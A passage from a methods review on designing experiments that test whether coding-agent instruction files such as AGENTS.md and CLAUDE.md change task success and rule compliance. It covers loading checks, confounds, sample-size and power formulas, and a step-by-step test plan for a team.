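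Dhuri avoided this problem by saving the same file under four names: `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `QWEN.md`. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan's script added an import line to `CLAUDE.md` whenever a condition included an `AGENTS.md`. Claude Code therefore loaded the rule that contradicted his comment rule, so the contradiction's lack of detectable effect was not due to the file going unread.

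An experimenter can check whether an agent receives the instruction file by adding a harmless rule that agents never follow unprompted, such as McMillan's comment rule. A few trial runs are better than one, because an agent may ignore a rule it has received.

Harnesses can also insert the text in different places. Khatri used the system prompt for Claude Code but not for Codex, which had no option for adding to it. A difference between the two agents could therefore come from the placement, but comparisons between arms for the same agent are not affected. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, models gave about equal weight to style rules in system prompts, project files and user messages, so the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A team that only wants to know how its file works in practice can avoid the question by using each harness's normal loading method.

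An instruction file's estimated effect is closer to zero when a README or other documentation contains much of the same information. A team deciding whether to keep its file should test it with those other documents in place, because its agents will have them in normal use. A researcher who wants to know whether the information itself helps should remove them from every arm of the experiment.

Updating the model or harness between arms can bias the estimate in either direction. McMillan kept Claude Code at fixed versions in separate installations so that it could not update itself. Opus 4.7 needed a newer version than the other models, so he did not attribute differences between Opus 4.7 and the others to the model alone. Khatri ran the first repeat with Claude Code on his own computer and the other two on a remote server. When he left out the first repeat, success rates stayed between 53%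 and 55% in every arm.

Jarmak recommends fixing the model version and settings, prompts, code, tools, permissions, harness and scoring program. If the provider offers no fixed model version, the experimenter should record the dates of the runs. Running the arms in random order during the same period reduces the chance that an unnoticed update affects only one arm.

Without a neutral file, any effect of the extra text itself biases the estimate. The bias could go either way, because the text could distract the agent or make it more careful. Of the eight studies, only Dhuri's used a neutral file with no checkable rules, although its security tests lacked some of the planned comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested random rules, which partly serve the same purpose, but some of those rules could affect the agent's work.

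### How many tasks an experiment needs

Many of these experiments were also too small to detect modest effects. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment produces a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

Suppose an agent attempts each task once with the file and once without it. Let d be the share of tasks on which the two arms have different outcomes, and let Δ be the true difference in success rate. The number of tasks needed is approximately

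n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / Δ² = 7.84 × d / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. If the arms disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point effect takes

7.84 × 0.20 / 0.10² = 157 tasks

This falls within the 120 to 200 tasks that Khatri estimated by simulation. Detecting the 2.4-point gain that Gloaguen and colleagues estimated for developer-written files would take about 2,700 tasks, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed.

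| True difference in success rate | Tasks needed if the arms disagree on 20% | Tasks needed if the arms disagree on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 70 | 139 |
| 10 points | 157 | 314 |
| 5 points | 627 | 1,254 |
| 2.4 points | 2,722 | 5,444 |

The 20% assumption is realistic for CTXBENCH. The gain with developer-written files was 13 successes in 552 attempts, or about 1.25 standard errors from zero. If the test matched attempts by task and agent, the number of attempts with different outcomes is about

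(13 / 1.25)² = 108

or 20% of the total. The same calculation gives about 22% for each of the other two comparisons on CTXBENCH.

These numbers apply only if both arms use the same tasks. With separate sets of tasks and success rates near 50%, each arm would need about 392 tasks to detect a 10-point difference. Both arms must also start each task from the same code. Jarmak describes planning an experiment in which the repository in one arm would be changed before the agent saw it, and she treated the pairing as invalid for that reason.

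Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that an experiment can detect with 80% power:

Δ = 2.8 × √(d / n)

If adding the instruction file changes the outcome on 20% of the 138 tasks, the smallest average effect that can be reliably detected for a single agent is 10.7 points. Pooling all four agents in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues lowers this to about 5.3 points, if their outcomes are independent. Both figures are well above the estimated gain of 2.4 points.

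Zhang and colleagues had less statistical power than they suggest when they say their tests could detect an effect of about 15 percentage points. When they compared each of seven rule files with a no-rules baseline, outcomes differed on 16 to 30 of the 58 tasks, or 39% on average. At that rate, the experiment would miss a true 15-point effect more than half the time, and the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power is about 23 points. However, most of the tasks were borderline, and an effect should be larger on those than in the full benchmark.

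Small experiments also exaggerate the effects that do reach significance. Zhang and colleagues tested the removal of single rules on 35 tasks. For a significant result, at least six tasks had to change in one direction and none in the other, a difference of 17 points. If the true effect of a rule were 5 points, only a large overestimate could have reached significance. Their one significant result, an estimated 20-point benefit from forbidding unrelated refactoring, may therefore be much too high.

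Finding enough tasks is a bigger obstacle to a larger experiment than paying for the runs. At the average costs Gloaguen and colleagues reported for Claude Code, attempting 157 tasks with and without a developer-written file would cost about $385, and attempting 2,722 tasks both ways would cost about $6,700. Their filters kept one pull request in 41, so at the same rate 2,722 tasks would require about 112,000 pull requests.

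Compliance often needs a much smaller experiment, because a rule can change behaviour by tens of points. Suppose an agent follows a rule in 20% of runs without the file and 70% with it. For separate groups of runs, the number needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.84 × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.70 − 0.20)² = 12

The approximation is rough for so few runs, so 20 would be safer. If the agent follows the rule in 90% of runs without the file and 95% with it, each arm needs about 430 runs. A rule's effect is therefore harder to measure when the agent would usually follow the rule anyway.

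A rule that applies many times in each run provides more data, as McMillan's did on his longer tasks. He estimated from simulations that 50 sessions per condition gave at least 98% power to detect a 15-point change in compliance. For a 10-point change, power ranged from 70% for file length to 99% for the rule's position and for contradictions.

### Why more tasks help more than more repeats

Chance variation between runs affects even the average score on a large benchmark. Jarmak cites an analysis by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which overall success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at a temperature of 0, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. The runs began to diverge within the first few percent of generated tokens, and each difference affected what the model generated next.

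Repeating runs reduces this variation. In one of Jarmak's comparisons, one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the difference was 0.0035, and the largest gain on a single task, originally 0.300, had disappeared.

Repeats cannot reduce another source of uncertainty, which is that a file may help on some tasks and hurt on others. If an experiment has n tasks and r runs of each task in each arm, the variance of the estimated average effect is approximately

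(V_task + V_run / r) / n

V_task measures how much the file's true effect varies between tasks, and V_run measures the chance variation between runs. Adding repeats reduces only the error from V_run, but adding tasks reduces the error from both.

In the table's example, V_task is 0.05 and V_run is 0.15. These values are assumptions, chosen to add up to the 0.20 used in the sample-size calculation.

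| Design | Runs per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 157 tasks, 1 run each | 157 | 3.6 points |
| 157 tasks, 3 runs each | 471 | 2.5 points |
| 471 tasks, 1 run each | 471 | 2.1 points |
| 157 tasks, 10 runs each | 1,570 | 2.0 points |

Tripling the number of tasks is almost as effective here as running each of the original tasks ten times, and it takes less than a third as many runs. The advantage would be smaller if the file had a similar effect on every task.

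Repeated runs are still useful when there are few tasks. In Khatri's simulations with 17 tasks, increasing the number of runs from three to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. That is still short of 80%, but it is a larger improvement than his phrase "barely helps" suggests.

Conclusions about instruction files in general also require more projects, because all the tasks from one project test versions of the same file. The 138 tasks in CTXBENCH come from 12 projects, Lulla and colleagues' tasks come from 10, and Khatri's come from three. Adding tasks from the same projects would give a better estimate for those files but would not show how much the effect varies across other projects' files. A team testing only its own file does not have this problem.

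### A test for one team's file

The following design measures both task success and compliance for a single agent.

1. Decide what result would justify keeping the file. For example, a team might require a 20-point increase in compliance with its three most important rules, and reject the file if it lowers task success by 10 points or more. Setting these limits first prevents the team from adjusting them to fit the results.

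2. Collect tasks from recent pull requests, preferably ones newer than the model's training data. Restore the code to its earlier state and remove the later history. Describe each task as a developer normally would. Check that the hidden tests fail on the old code, pass with the developers' fix and accept another correct solution. Include enough tasks on which each of the chosen rules applies.

3. Prepare three arms: no file, the team's file, and a neutral file of similar length. Leave the README and other documentation in place. If a rule conflicts with a task, decide which should take priority and make the tests and compliance checks match that decision.

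4. Check that the harness loads the file. Add a harmless marker rule for a few trial runs, confirm that the agent follows it in some of them, and then remove the rule.

5. Fix the model, harness, settings and permissions. Start every run from a fresh copy of the project, and run the arms in random order over the same period.

6. Try about 20 tasks with and without the file to estimate how often the outcomes differ. Use the formula to choose the number of tasks, and add a margin because the estimate is rough. If the outcomes differ on four of 20 tasks, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If the team cannot collect enough tasks, it should calculate the smallest effect it could detect before it starts the main experiment.

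7. Consider whether screening for borderline tasks is worth the cost. With three screening runs per task, and a quarter of the tasks borderline, screening saves runs only if the team will test more than four arms. It makes more sense for a team that plans to test several versions of its file. The team should discard the screening scores and keep some reliably solved tasks to detect harm.

8. Run every task once in each arm before adding repeats. If there are too few tasks, run each one at least three times, the minimum that Jarmak recommends.

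9. Score success with the hidden tests. Score each rule separately with a program where possible, and leave out runs in which the rule did not apply. Use the same checks in all three arms, because agents may follow some rules spontaneously. Where a person has to judge the result, hide which arm it came from.

10. Compare the arms task by task. If there are repeats, average the runs for each task before comparing them, so that three runs of one task do not count as three separate tasks. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in success and for the change in compliance with each rule. The difference from the no-file arm estimates the effect of adding the file, and the difference from the neutral arm estimates how much of it comes from the rules. To rule out a 10-point loss in success, the whole interval must lie above −10 points. If the file has no true effect and the arms disagree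 on 20% of tasks, 157 tasks give about an 80% chance of showing this.

11. Keep the tasks and scoring programs, and repeat the test after a major change to the model, the harness or the file. Screen again if the model changes, because its borderline tasks may no longer be the same.
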